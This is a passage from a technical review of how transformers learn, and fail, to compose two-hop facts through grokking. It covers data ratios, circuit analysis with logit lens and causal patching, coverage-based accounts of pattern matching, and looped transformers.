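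### Data distribution or data size

Raising φ also makes the training set larger, and either change could explain the faster generalisation. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) attributes it mainly to the larger training set. It defines the critical data size as the smallest number of samples with which a model both fits its training data and reaches its final test accuracy. It hypothesises that a model with enough data generalises late, that one with more data generalises sooner, and that one with still more data memorises and generalises at the same time.

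Wang and colleagues separated the effect of data size from that of data distribution by holding φ at 9 and varying the number of entities, so that atomic facts and compositions grew in proportion. The gap in epochs between the training curve and the ID test curve hardly changed, and OOD accuracy stayed at zero at every size. Other values of φ gave the same pattern, and they suggest that grokking depends on a critical data distribution rather than a critical data size.

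This result is less surprising given how many facts each solution has to store. At φ = 7.2, a model that memorises everything stores 313,600 items, about four times as many as a model that uses the rule. The rule requires storing each atomic fact at most twice, once for each hop, or 80,000 items. Doubling the number of entities doubles both totals, so the ratio stays the same. Raising φ to 18 increases the memorised total to 724,000, about nine times the total for the rule.

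The experiment is evidence against a fixed critical number of examples, but it is compatible with Varma and colleagues' account of circuit efficiency. The circuit that generalises on modular addition needs a fixed parameter norm, whereas in the two-hop task it must also store 20 facts for each new entity, so the norm it needs grows with the graph. The critical number of examples should then grow too, while the critical ratio stays roughly constant.

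*Grokking in the Wild* (2025) adopts this second reading. It assumes that a given architecture has a minimum φ below which grokking does not occur, and uses that minimum to derive how many links a knowledge base needs. The number of links matters because, in the present graph, φ cannot exceed the average number of ID facts leaving an entity. If each entity had only three outgoing facts, φ would stay below 3 even if training included every possible ID composition.

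Wang and colleagues' experiments do not establish that φ itself is the deciding quantity. Every entity in their graphs has 20 outgoing facts, so φ always rises with the share of possible compositions that the model sees. A graph with 40 facts per entity would separate the two. At φ = 7.2, training would then cover 19% of the ID compositions instead of 38%. An unchanged delay would favour φ over coverage.

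Dataset size still affects the length of a run. Wang and colleagues compared their datasets in epochs, and an epoch on ten times as much data takes ten times as many steps. Venuto and Venuto compared their small graph with the full one over the same number of steps, using an altered format for the atomic facts. The model on the full graph learned more slowly, which they attribute to the graph's lower density, since each entity has only 20 of the 200 relations. But the full graph has ten times as many atomic facts, so the model would have made far fewer passes over them. Its training accuracy also rose more slowly, as one would expect with fewer passes.

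For a first attempt, the small graph needs less compute. It has 4,000 atomic facts, and at Venuto and Venuto's ratio of 12.6 the training set contains 47,880 compositions. But a 5% split leaves only about 200 OOD-OOD queries, which is enough to tell 0% accuracy from 50% but not to measure a small improvement.

### Larger models and longer names

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger models at φ = 5.4, 9 and 18. The larger models needed fewer steps but showed the same pattern of success and failure. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B (about 1.5 billion parameters) on their version of the dataset. It too learned ID-ID queries before OOD-ID ones, though its OOD-ID accuracy fluctuated widely. Ye and colleagues do not report its accuracy on queries with an OOD second hop, so this run does not show whether larger models do better on the hardest kinds.

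Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested the effect of model size on composition using invented biographies in English. They trained models of 124, 354 and 774 million parameters and left one group of people out of all compositions in training. All three models correctly answered 93 to 94% of single-fact questions about that group but only 1% of two-hop questions. The results reveal little about the effect of size, because the models in this baseline had hardly any skill to transfer. Even for the other group, practice on two-hop questions raised accuracy to only 8%. The design also cannot show which hop fails, because it splits people instead of facts and allows no links between the groups, which makes every query about the excluded group OOD-OOD.

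The remaining simplification is to make each entity one token, whereas real names usually take several and share parts with other names. Wang and colleagues tested this at φ = 12.6 by giving each entity a first and a last name. With 50 first names and 50 last names for 2,000 entities, each name was shared by 40 entities on average. When more entities shared a name, ID accuracy took longer to rise but always did eventually. OOD accuracy stayed at zero. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the delay to the smaller vocabulary, which gives the model fewer embeddings and so makes it effectively smaller. A rebuild with realistic names therefore needs more training steps before a low ID score counts as a failure. Changing the tokens for relations made no notable difference in preliminary tests.

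## Finding why the second hop fails

A model that knows two facts but cannot chain them may have failed to identify the bridge entity, or may have identified it but failed to look up the second fact. The accuracy pattern in the two-hop test suggests that the second lookup fails, and experiments inside the network show why.

### The two-hop circuit

Wang and colleagues traced the computation in their eight-layer model with the logit lens and causal patching, using 300 training compositions from a run with φ = 9. At each position and layer, they swapped in the state from a query that differed in one token and counted how often the answer changed. They repeated the measurements at checkpoints throughout grokking.

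After grokking, the model answered a query such as (Barack, wife, born in) in two steps:

1. Layers 1 to 5 retrieve Michelle from "Barack" and "wife" and store the result at the position of "wife". At the position of "born in", they only carry the relation forward.
2. Layers 6 to 8 combine Michelle with "born in" and retrieve 1964.

Changing "Barack" or "wife" did not affect the state at "born in" after layer 5, so the second lookup starts only in the upper layers.

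Michelle was readable at "wife" from the start, but at saturation the state containing Michelle had very little effect on the answer. That effect grew during grokking, and "born in" became easier to read at its own position after layer 5. Wang and colleagues infer that the model first memorised compositions by linking all three input tokens directly to the answer, and built the second hop later.

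They also checked OOD queries such as (Malia, mother, brother) and found that the states after layer 5 still contained the bridge entity and the second relation. The first five layers had supplied everything the second lookup needed, so the failure must occur in the last three layers.

### Why the upper layers lack some facts

Suppose the model has learned, as a single fact, that Michelle's brother is Craig. When "Michelle" is part of the input, layers 1 to 5 can retrieve Craig. But when the query is (Malia, mother, brother), which asks for the brother of Malia's mother, Michelle becomes available only after layer 5, and a standard transformer cannot run the earlier layers again. Because each layer has its own weights, layers 6 to 8 need a second copy of the fact to retrieve Craig.

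Wang and colleagues explain which facts get a second copy by counting what each solution has to store. For the training set with φ = 7.2, the count is:

| Stored items | Memorising everything | Two-hop circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Compositions | 273,600 | 0 |
| Second copies, in the upper layers | 0 | about 38,000 |
| Total | 313,600 | about 78,000 |

If storing fewer items takes smaller weights, weight decay favours the circuit, as in Varma and colleagues' account of circuit efficiency.

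The same count explains the OOD failure. The 38,000 second copies are of ID facts, nearly all of which serve as second hops in training. No training composition uses the 2,000 OOD facts as second hops, so copying them upwards as well would add 2,000 items without reducing the training loss, and weight decay would tend to remove these copies if they appeared. This would be true for any run length and any number of ID compositions, which fits the flat OOD curves at every length and ratio tested.

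The count is only a rough proxy for the size of the weights, and nobody has measured how many facts each group of layers holds. At φ = 1, memorising would take 78,000 items and the circuit about 64,000, so the circuit should already be favoured, but the count does not predict how many training steps the change would take. The evidence that the second lookup happens in the upper layers is stronger than the evidence for why it forms.

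*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives the same explanation for an eight-layer transformer that never answered more than 1.2% of OOD questions correctly. But the model's ID accuracy stayed below 32%, so it had not learned to compose reliably even with practised facts.

### When both lookups use the same layers

If missing copies cause the failure, the model should not fail on a task that needs only one copy of each fact. Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture on such a task. It had 1,000 entities, each with 20 attributes such as age, and each attribute took one of 20 ordered values. The model learned these values as atomic facts, along with comparisons such as whether one entity is younger than another. The researchers kept 10% of the atomic facts out of all training comparisons.

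The model eventually compared entities correctly even when it had seen each one's value only as a standalone fact, though, as with composition, this came long after saturation. Layers 1 to 5 retrieved each entity's value at that entity's position. Neither lookup depends on the other's result, so both can use the same stored facts. The upper layers then only had to compare two values. With 20 possible values, there are 400 ordered pairs, and comparing them requires no facts about particular entities.

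This contrast supports the storage explanation but does not rule out others. The comparison task might also be easier to generalise because it has three possible answers and follows a simple ordering, whereas a composition ends with a lookup among 2,000 entities.

Wang and colleagues also built a harder version, in which the training data omitted the OOD entities' values and included only some of their comparisons with ID entities. Comparing two OOD entities then required finding two ID entities that linked them. The grokked transformer scored 99.3%. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading language models of the time, received the facts in their prompts and scored between 11% and 37%. Guessing would score 33%. Gemini scored lowest when it wrote out its reasoning, largely because it often concluded that the question had no definite answer. Much stronger models have since replaced both,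 so these scores are now only of historical interest.

The transformer had inferred most of the OOD entities' values from the comparisons, without training on them directly, and it used the same parallel circuit as before.

### Removing a fact from the second hop

Ye and colleagues divide learning on the two-hop task into three stages: memorisation, success on ID-ID queries and, much later, success on OOD-ID queries. The circuit would lead us to expect this order. The query (Malia, mother, born in) needs an OOD fact only in the lower layers, which store all the atomic facts, while (Barack, wife, brother) needs one in the upper layers.

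The four kinds of query don't show why an OOD fact fails as a second hop. The fact has never appeared in any composition, so the model may lack practice with it in that position or in compositions generally. To separate these explanations, Ye and colleagues removed every training composition that used certain facts as the second hop, but still allowed those facts as first hops. In the earlier example, the model would train on the state where Michelle's home town is, but never on the home town of Barack's wife.

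The model failed on test queries that used the chosen facts as second hops, but its accuracy on other queries did not change. This happened both when training contained only compositions and when it also contained the atomic facts. The model could know a fact on its own and use it as a first hop, yet still fail to use it as a second hop.

This experiment supports the storage explanation better than the comparison task does, because it keeps the task the same and changes only where the facts appear. It also confirms that a query labelled ID can fail because the model had too little training on its second hop. When an ID score is low, it is therefore worth counting how often each test query's second fact served as a second hop in training.

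Ye and colleagues found a matching result in a three-hop version with 1,000 entities, 8,000 ID facts and 2,000 OOD facts. Of the seven kinds of chain that included an OOD fact, the model learned only the kind in which the first fact was OOD and the other two were ID. It failed on chains with an OOD fact in the middle, even when the last fact was ID.

### A readable bridge is not always a used one

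A readable bridge entity need not affect the answer, and Ye and colleagues measured how misleading the logit lens can be when used alone. They read the state at the first relation after layer 5 and recorded how often the bridge entity came out on top:

| Stage | Bridge readable after an ID first hop | Bridge readable after an OOD first hop | Unseen compositions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 92.1% | 67.7% | Very few |
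| ID generalisation | 98.8% | 81.3% | ID-ID |
| Cross-distribution generalisation | 99.9% | 99.8% | ID-ID and OOD-ID |

The model could therefore produce a readable bridge for more than nine in ten ID first hops before it could chain facts.

The figure is high because training on the single fact (Barack, wife) teaches the model to output Michelle at "wife", and the state at that position is identical in the longer query (Barack, wife, born in). The states are identical because a position in a decoder-only transformer cannot draw on later ones. Reading Michelle's name there shows that the model knows the fact, but her name would be readable even if the later layers ignored the state when answering the longer query.

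The second-stage results for ID and OOD first hops, 98.8% and 81.3%, are clearly different, although Ye and colleagues claim there was no significant difference. Their other method supports the claim better. They inserted the state into another query and let the remaining layers process it before reading the result, which gave success rates of 99.9% and 98.6%. In the second stage, the model still could not answer OOD-ID queries reliably.

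To test whether the model used the bridge, they designed a stricter form of causal patching. For example, they might insert the state at "wife" from (Barack, wife, born in) into (Bill, wife, home town). The patch succeeds only if the answer becomes Chicago, Michelle's home town. Chicago is the answer to neither original query, so the model can reach it only by treating the inserted state as Michelle and applying "home town" to it.

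During memorisation, patching almost never worked at any position or layer, even though 92.1% of the ID bridges were readable. After the model began to generalise, patching worked mainly at the first relation in the middle layers. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* reports a similar gap in transformers with shared layers, where the bridge for OOD queries became readable well before the model answered them correctly.

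The opposite error is also possible, because a model can use a bridge that cannot be read with the logit lens. Ye and colleagues trained a model on ID compositions and OOD atomic facts, leaving out all the ID atomic facts. Early in training, the model could answer some of the missing ID facts individually, so the bridge was partly readable. That ability then declined while accuracy on ID-ID queries continued to rise, because the model was composing with intermediate states that no longer translated into the bridge's name.

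### How states for the same entity converge

A model can reach Michelle as Barack's wife, Marian's daughter or Malia's mother. If these three routes produce very different states after layer 5, the upper layers have to learn to handle each one separately. If the states are nearly the same, a second fact practised after one route also works after the others. Ye and colleagues propose that generalisation depends on this convergence, which they call clustering.

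They measured it with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each bridge entity, they averaged the states produced by ID first hops to get a centre c, and calculated

cohesion = average of cos(hᵢ, c)

alignment = average of cos(gⱼ, c)

where the hᵢ are the states from ID first hops and the gⱼ are those from OOD first hops. Each entity in the standard graph has on average 19 incoming ID facts and one incoming OOD fact, so most of these centres rest on many routes and most alignment scores on very few.

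Cohesion rose as the model learned ID-ID queries. Alignment rose later, together with accuracy on OOD-ID queries. When half or more of the atomic facts were OOD, both alignment and OOD-ID accuracy stayed low. The late rise in alignment would explain why OOD-ID queries take so long to learn. The upper layers can already use Michelle's usual state, but the state produced by (Malia, mother) has to move close to it first.

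Zhang and colleagues tested whether the upper layers treat these states as interchangeable, which correlated curves alone do not show. They took a training composition, replaced its bridge state with one from another atomic fact that led to the same entity, and checked whether the answer changed. Early in training it often did. Replacements from ID facts began to work as ID-ID accuracy rose, and replacements from OOD facts began to work later, as OOD-ID accuracy rose. Inserting random noise lowered accuracy, which confirms that the answer depended on the replaced state.

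Further support comes from a task with no atomic facts. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer on the output of a composition of two random functions, f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃), without showing it the intermediate value. The only evidence that two pairs (x₁, x₂) were equivalent was that they gave the same answer with the same x₃. The more such shared contexts the training data contained, the more tightly the states clustered and the sooner the model generalised. Causal patching confirmed that the clusters affected the answers.

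Chang and colleagues also found that these clusters need not align with the vocabulary embeddings, so the logit lens can miss them. That makes sense here, since training never required the model to output the intermediate value.

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues removed some ID facts from the atomic training examples but kept the compositions that began with them. For example, the model might see (Barack, wife, born in) → 1964 but never (Barack, wife) → Michelle. It still learned to answer queries about the missing facts, at about the same time as it generalised to ID-ID queries. The state at "wife" had apparently joined a cluster that other atomic facts about Michelle had already made readable.

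Ye and colleagues call success on OOD-ID queries illusory, as it relies on states shaped by ID facts. This seems too harsh, since giving an entity the same internal form, whatever route led to it, is a reasonable way to compose facts. Their evidence does show that this success depends on the rest of the data, because it disappears when the ID atomic facts are missing.

They call clustering necessary but not sufficient for generalisation, and the "not sufficient" part is well supported. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, cohesion levelled off early while ID-ID accuracy was still rising, so the model had to learn the second lookup separately. A simpler argument is that the state at "wife" is identical in (Barack, wife, born in) and (Barack, wife, brother), because the second relation comes later, yet the model answers only the first correctly. The quality of the bridge state therefore cannot explain the difference.

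Whether this clustering is necessary is less certain. Chang and colleagues changed their task so that x₂ also affected the final step directly. After 36,000 epochs on about four fifths of the possible ID combinations, the model reached 96% ID accuracy with a separate cluster for each combination of intermediate value and x₂, rather than one for each intermediate value. One cluster per entity is therefore not required in every task, though some consistency between states may still be necessary.

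### What the upper layers learn from a single fact

According to the storage explanation, training gives the model no reason to copy OOD facts into the upper layers. Yet the model trains on every OOD fact individually, and each training example passes through all eight layers. Zhang and colleagues explain that the upper layers still don't learn the fact because the lower layers have already retrieved the answer. For the query (Michelle, brother), layers 1 to 5 retrieve Craig, and layers 6 to 8 only have to convert that result into an output, which they can do without referring to Michelle.

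They tested this by blocking attention from the relation to the earlier position that the lookup depends on, in three consecutive layers at a time:

| Query | Attention blocked | In the lower layers | In layers 6 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Michelle, brother) | From "brother" to "Michelle" | Accuracy falls sharply | Little effect |
| (Barack, wife, born in) | From "born in" to "wife" | Almost no effect | Accuracy falls to nearly zero |

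The two lookups therefore take place in different layers. Learning a single fact does not train layers 6 to 8 to retrieve anything from an entity and a relation, which they must do in the second hop.

Zhang and colleagues got a consistent result from a second test, in which they used only a linear map (a fixed matrix) to predict the final state at the relation from its state after layer 5. The prediction was almost perfect for atomic facts and considerably worse for two-hop queries. This fits the idea that the upper layers pass on a finished answer for atomic facts but still have to perform a lookup for two-hop queries. On its own, the test is weaker evidence, because a nearly linear change doesn't show what the layers have stored.

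The most direct test was to train the missing facts into the upper layers. Zhang and colleagues took the model after 3.5 million steps and collected its layer-5 states for entities and relations from the training compositions. For each OOD fact, they fed the matching pair of states into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to output the answer (for example, Craig for Michelle and "brother"). They alternated this with ordinary training to preserve the model's existing abilities. Accuracy on ID-OOD and OOD-OOD queries had stayed near zero for millions of steps, but it improved substantially within 7,750 steps of this training.

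Supplying the facts in the right layers and the right form largely corrected the fault, which is strong evidence of where it lies. The result is weaker evidence that the model generalises, because the extra training included no complete OOD compositions but did train the model on exactly the second half of the test queries.

### Architecture or training data

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the transformer's design, which prevents later layers from using facts stored in earlier ones. The circuit evidence supports this as an explanation of why the model needs two copies of each fact, but it does not show that a standard transformer cannot make the second copy. The model can make second copies, since it does so for about 38,000 ID facts.

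Venuto and Venuto provide evidence that the training data can affect whether the second hop fails. They kept the standard eight-layer architecture but also presented every atomic fact in the position that a second hop normally occupies. The model then learned to compose OOD facts without seeing any OOD compositions in training, so using separate weights in each layer does not make this impossible.

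Venuto and Venuto also found that presenting only the OOD facts in the second-hop position did not work. The model succeeded only when the ID facts appeared in the same format. This complicates the simplest explanation based on position, that the model just needs practice with the OOD facts there. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the ID facts connect the new format to the compositions the model already knows, so that it handles both with the same upper-layer computation. They did not trace the circuit in the successful model to confirm this, and their main experiments used only the small graph.

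## Checking whether a passing model has learned the rule

A model that answers OOD compositions correctly, as Venuto and Venuto's did, may do so without finding the bridge entity and then looking up a second fact. Its method may instead be one that stops working when someone adds a new fact. A late rise in accuracy can accompany either kind of solution, so it doesn't show which one the model has learned.

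### Three ways to pass the same test

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, Kaiyu He and colleagues at the University of Texas at Dallas reached high accuracy on the same OOD queries with three different training sets. They used the standard graph, with φ = 18, and looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times so that both hops can use the same stored facts.

In the earlier example, the OOD facts are that Malia's mother is Michelle and that Michelle's brother is Craig. The test query (Malia, mother, brother) needs both. The training sets differed in how much practice they gave with these facts:

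| Training set | Added compositions | OOD answers reliable | Bridge readable in middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural grokking | None | After about 1 million steps | Yes |
| Practice in both positions | (Malia, mother, born in) → 1964 and (Barack, wife, brother) → Craig | Within 300,000 steps | Yes |
| Practice in the second hop only | (Barack, wife, brother) → Craig | Late, as in grokking | No |

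The natural run saturated at about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the right bridge entity began to appear consistently in the logit lens for OOD queries. The model then learned to use that entity, and its answers became stable after 1 million steps.

When training included OOD facts in both positions, the bridge was readable for every correct OOD answer by step 300,000. The training set never contained the test queries, since each added composition paired one OOD fact with one ID fact. He and colleagues conclude that the path through the bridge forms early for ID facts, and that grokking takes long because the model is slow to bring rarely practised facts into that path, not because it develops a new way of reasoning. They infer that training can stop at saturation if compositions are plentiful.

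The comparison is uneven because the natural run solved a harder problem, having never seen an OOD fact in any chain. Once a model has been trained on chains that include each OOD fact, the test query is effectively an ID-ID query, and at φ = 18 even Wang and colleagues' standard transformer mastered those before saturation. The claim that both models follow the same path also relies on the logit lens, which shows that Michelle can be read from each model's hidden states but not that both models use that representation in the same way.

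He and colleagues call the third outcome fake grokking, because accuracy rose late but the answers did not come through a readable bridge. The logit lens can miss a bridge, however, as it did in a model that Chang and colleagues trained without ever showing it the intermediate results. When they added all 2,500 of these results to the training data, the logit lens could read them from the third layer on. (They also made the two steps use the same function in that run, so the added examples may not be the whole cause.)

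The model trained by He and colleagues had seen every atomic fact, so its missing bridge is more informative than the one in Chang and colleagues' first run. It is still puzzling, because the query combines an unpractised first hop with a practised second hop, and standard transformers that learn to answer such queries do develop a readable bridge. Causal patching would have been a firmer test. The results after the researchers added new facts are better evidence that this model differs from the other two.

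### Adding facts after training

He and colleagues created 2,000 new atomic facts by joining existing entities and relations in pairs the model had not seen. They then trained each model further (fine-tuned it) on these facts, along with 8,000 of the old ID facts to limit forgetting. The data also included compositions of the old facts, but none that used a new fact.

Suppose two of the new facts are that Sasha's mother is Michelle and that Michelle's husband is Barack. The results depended on where the new fact came in the query:

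- **New fact in the first hop**, as in (Sasha, mother, born in): the naturally grokked model often recovered Michelle, and could then answer 1964 immediately.
- **New fact in the second hop**, as in (Marian, daughter, husband): the model recovered Michelle but failed to answer Barack.

The model trained with practice in both positions behaved the same way. The fake-grokked model memorised the new facts but did not learn to combine them with old ones.

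The failure in the second hop resembles what Ye and colleagues found in standard transformers, but it is more surprising here. A looped transformer needs only one copy of each fact, so the layers that learned who Michelle's husband is also perform the second hop. Fine-tuning may teach them to retrieve Barack from the embedding of "Michelle", whereas the second hop starts from a state that the first hop produced. If that state were fully interchangeable with the embedding, the model should be able to use the new fact in the second hop immediately. He and colleagues did not test this explanation.

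Their test is also demanding. The original OOD facts became reliable only about 900,000 steps after saturation, and He and colleagues say that new facts would need either another grokking phase or much more data. Fine-tuning also offered less practice at composition. If the 8,000 old facts were spread evenly, each entity kept about four of them, so φ could not exceed about 4, compared with 18 in the original training. The result shows that the circuit does not extend to new second-hop facts straight away, but leaves open whether it eventually would.

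He et al. acknowledge that they tested only transformers with shared layers and tried only a few training sets. Runs often took more than a million steps, so they could not try more, and nobody knows which other data would produce fake grokking. They also say that standard transformers appear unable to compose separately learned facts, but Venuto and Venuto's success with reformatted facts suggests that this claim is too strong.

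### Functional equivalence and coverage

Whether a test query demands more than recombining familiar pieces can be worked out from the training data alone. Chang and colleagues, in a paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, define two ideas for this purpose. Take a training set with five compositions:

| Composition | Answer |
|---|---|
| (Barack, wife, born in) | 1964 |
| (Marian, daughter, born in) | 1964 |
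| (Marian, daughter, home town) | Chicago |
| (Craig, sister, home town) | Chicago |
| (Barack, wife, college) | Princeton |

The fragments (Barack, wife) and (Marian, daughter) both appear with "born in" and give the same answer, which is evidence that they are interchangeable. (Marian, daughter) and (Craig, sister) likewise give the same answer for "home town". A learner can therefore answer the unseen query (Craig, sister, college) without representing Michelle. It can replace (Craig, sister) with (Marian, daughter) and then with (Barack, wife), which produces the training example (Barack, wife, college), whose answer is Princeton.

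Two fragments are functionally k-equivalent if they meet two conditions:

1. The training data contain at least k contexts in which both fragments appear.
2. The fragments give the same answer in every context they share.

The k-coverage of a training set is the set of inputs that a chain of such replacements connects to a training example. In the example above, (Craig, sister, college) is in the coverage for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because no two fragments share two contexts.

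A higher k makes coincidental matches less likely. Doug's wife, Kamala Harris, was also born in 1964, so adding (Doug, wife, born in) → 1964 would make Doug's wife equivalent to Barack's at k = 1, and the learner would wrongly conclude that she went to Princeton. In a random task with 50 equally likely answers, two unrelated fragments agree in one shared context 2% of the time and in two shared contexts 0.04% of the time.

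Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalising by replacing fragments of an input with equivalent ones. A learner that relies on this alone cannot answer reliably outside its coverage, the set of inputs that such replacements can reach from the training data, however long it trains.

### How well coverage predicts success

They tested this on random two-step tasks with 50 tokens, using the eight-layer transformer described earlier. The training set had 10,000 examples, about a sixth of the possible ID combinations. Accuracy rose much faster on test queries supported by more shared contexts, and queries with little evidence lagged even after extensive training. On queries outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at about 2%, chance level, throughout 50,000 epochs.

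The clustering of internal states followed the same order. The gap in cosine similarity between pairs of states with the same intermediate result and pairs with different ones was 0.28 for queries inside the coverage only at k below 3, 0.43 at k = 3, 0.50 above that, and zero for queries outside the coverage.

Coverage at k = 1 sets a limit on pattern matching but does not guarantee success. With only 5,000 training examples, every ID test query was already inside it, yet the model needed about 20,000 to generalise soon after fitting its training data. Chang and colleagues also proved how the requirement grows. For a two-step task with n tokens, a learner that needs k shared contexts requires a training set of about

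N ≈ nᶜ, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

ignoring logarithmic factors. At k = 2, c is 2.25. The measured exponent was 2.26 for the eight-layer model, which means that doubling the number of tokens multiplies the data needed by about 4.8. It stayed between 2.13 and 2.28 for transformers from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models did not escape the requirement.

In these measurements, a run counted as successful only if ID accuracy reached 99% within 100 epochs of training accuracy reaching 99%. They therefore show how much data a model needs to generalise soon after fitting the training data, and a model that trains for longer might need less.

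A model can also reach high accuracy inside the coverage with a fragmented solution, as happened in the task where x₂ affects the last step directly. Increasing the model to 1.5 billion parameters did not significantly help on that task under the usual training limit. Training the model to write out the intermediate result helped somewhat, but it still did not generalise perfectly.

### Which successes count as pattern matching

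Chang and colleagues contrast pattern matching with two other ways to generalise. One uses a general property of an operation, such as a + b always equalling b + a. The other reuses the same computation in several steps, for example in transformers with shared layers. By this classification, a standard transformer that learns in-distribution compositions through grokking is pattern matching.

Their definition compares inputs of equal length, so it does not directly cover training sets that mix single facts with compositions. A simple extension is to treat a single fact as a composition with a blank second relation. (Malia, mother, blank) and (Barack, wife, blank) then share a context and both give Michelle, which brings (Malia, mother, born in) inside the coverage. (Barack, wife, brother) stays outside, because no route to Michelle has appeared with "brother" in training. Applied to the results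 so far, the extension gives:

| Model | Query | Inside the extended coverage? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ID-ID | Nearly always | Learned late |
| Standard | OOD-ID | Yes, through the blank alone | Learned later still |
| Standard | OOD fact in second hop | No | Fails |
| Looped, natural grokking | OOD-OOD | No | Learned after about 1 million steps |
| Looped, second-hop practice | The same queries | Yes | Learned late, without a readable bridge |
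| Looped, practice in both positions | The same queries | Yes | Learned within 300,000 steps |
| Looped, natural grokking | New fact in first hop | Yes | Often works at once |
| Looped, natural grokking | New fact in second hop | No | Fails at first |

The extension also suggests why standard transformers learn OOD-ID queries later. At φ = 7.2, two ID routes to Michelle share an average of about 2.7 second relations in training, plus the blank. The OOD route (Malia, mother) shares only the blank with other routes, and Chang and colleagues found that models generalise slowly to queries with so little evidence. Nobody has tested this prediction directly.

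Only the naturally grokked looped model did better than replacement can, and it did so on the original OOD facts but not on new facts in the second hop. Both kinds of extra practice brought the test queries within the coverage, so high accuracy afterwards is weak evidence that a model has learned a reusable rule. The evidence that the model with practice in both positions had learned more than the fake-grokked one is that its bridge was readable and it succeeded with new first-hop facts.

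### A direct link from the first entity to the answer

A test can also be too simple to require two steps. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained models on single facts and on examples in which each bridge entity maps to itself. The models then answered two-hop queries that never appeared in training. A one-layer network also answered them, even though it only adds up the scores each input token contributes to each possible answer and cannot perform one lookup after another.

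In the earlier example, the token "Barack" had come to raise the scores of both Michelle and 1964, and the relations determined whether the output was a person or a year. This is enough to answer correctly when each entity starts only one chain. If Barack's wife, mother and daughter were all possible bridges, "Barack" would raise the scores of three birth years, and adding a fixed score for "wife" could not in general pick the right year for every person.

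Lin and colleagues raised the number of first relations from one to nine, and the accuracy of the one-layer network and a standard transformer fell together. Three newer transformer designs also became less accurate. The similar curves are a reason to distrust success on a graph with few branches, though they do not prove that the larger models used the same shortcut. In Wang and colleagues' graph, 400 chains start from each entity, which makes this shortcut much less useful.

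### A real algorithm over a limited set of facts

These tests are arguably too strict. A circuit that finds Michelle and then uses her to find 1964 carries out both steps of the rule, and a grokked standard transformer does this for hundreds of thousands of compositions that were absent from training. If it fails on a new fact, that fact may not be stored where the second step retrieves facts. In that case, the failure wouldn't show that the model hasn't learned the rule.

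Experiments by Zhang and colleagues support this defence. The grokked model could use bridge states from other routes, and it began to use the missing facts once its upper layers had learned them. In the patching, they also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a query that had a different answer, which ruled out the answer already being stored there.

A model can match patterns in Chang and colleagues' sense and still run a two-step circuit, so calling the result pattern matching does not refute the defence either. Their term describes which queries can be answered from the training data, and their patching experiments show that the model answers these queries through intermediate states that affect the output.

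The defence holds for circuits that researchers have traced in this way, but accuracy alone does not justify it, as the fake-grokked model shows. It is also of little use to anyone who plans to add facts later. It is accurate to say only that a grokked standard transformer can compose facts it has practised as second hops.

### A checklist

1. Split the test by query type. Count only queries for which the model knows both single facts, as Karmim and colleagues did in one of their analyses. Check which queries lie inside the coverage, and make sure that each entity starts several chains.

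2. Inspect the bridge. Look for it in the middle layers with the logit lens, then use causal patching, with the same-entity and random-noise controls, to check that the answer depends on it.

3. Add new facts. Join existing entities and relations in unused pairs, and fine-tune on these facts together with a sample of old facts and their compositions. Leave the new facts out of all compositions, and confirm that the model has memorised them.

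4. Retest with the new fact in the first hop, in the second hop and in both. Retest the old compositions too, in case fine-tuning has damaged them. Give a checkpoint from saturation the same fine-tuning as a control: if it does equally well, the later training did not make new facts easier to use. If the second hop fails, continue fine-tuning and record when, if ever, it begins to work, because an early failure may only be another delay.

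## Getting composition to work on facts seen only singly

A standard transformer looks up the second fact of a chain in its upper layers, but training on a fact by itself does not store it there. Researchers have overcome this either by changing the architecture so that both hops use the same stored facts, or by changing the training examples so that the model learns to use the missing facts in the second hop. They disagree about whether the obstacle is the separate layers or the way the model saw the facts.

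### One store of facts for both hops

Wang and colleagues argued that transformers need a way to share memory across layers, and tested a simple version by giving the lower four layers of their model the same weights as the upper four. When the lower layers store the single fact that Michelle's brother is Craig, the upper layers store it too. According to Zhang and Chen's summary, this model slowly learned to answer OOD queries at φ = 12.6.

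Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, extended the idea to looped transformers, in which each pass through the layers starts from the output of the previous one:

h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾), for r = 0, 1, …, R − 1

Here h⁽⁰⁾ is the embedded query, f is a stack of four layers, and R is the number of loops. The model computes its answer from h⁽ᴿ⁾. With R = 1 this is an ordinary four-layer transformer. With R = 2 it does as much computation as an eight-layer one, using half as many layer weights.

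The training graph was the standard size, with 5% of the facts OOD and φ = 7.2, so the results are comparable with the failures in standard models. OOD accuracy stayed at zero with a single pass but rose with more loops. The four-loop model first fitted its training data, then learned to answer ID queries, and began to answer OOD queries only when its ID accuracy was nearly perfect.

The four-loop model converged after about 2,000 epochs and the two-loop model after about 7,000. Four loops were also faster in hours, even though each pass through the model takes longer. (In describing the three stages of the four-loop model, Kohli and colleagues put OOD success at around 10⁴ epochs and overfitting at 10². These are only orders of magnitude, and 10⁴ is closer to their figure for the two-loop model.)

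At their batch size of 512, an epoch is about 610 steps, so 7,000 epochs is roughly 4.3 million steps. That is more than twice the length of Wang and colleagues' longest run, so their standard transformer may also have just needed more time. Two results count against this. Kohli and colleagues trained an eight-layer standard transformer as a control for the two-loop model, and its OOD accuracy stayed at zero. Zhang and colleagues' 3.5-million-step run used larger batches, so it made several times as many passes over the data as the two-loop model needed.

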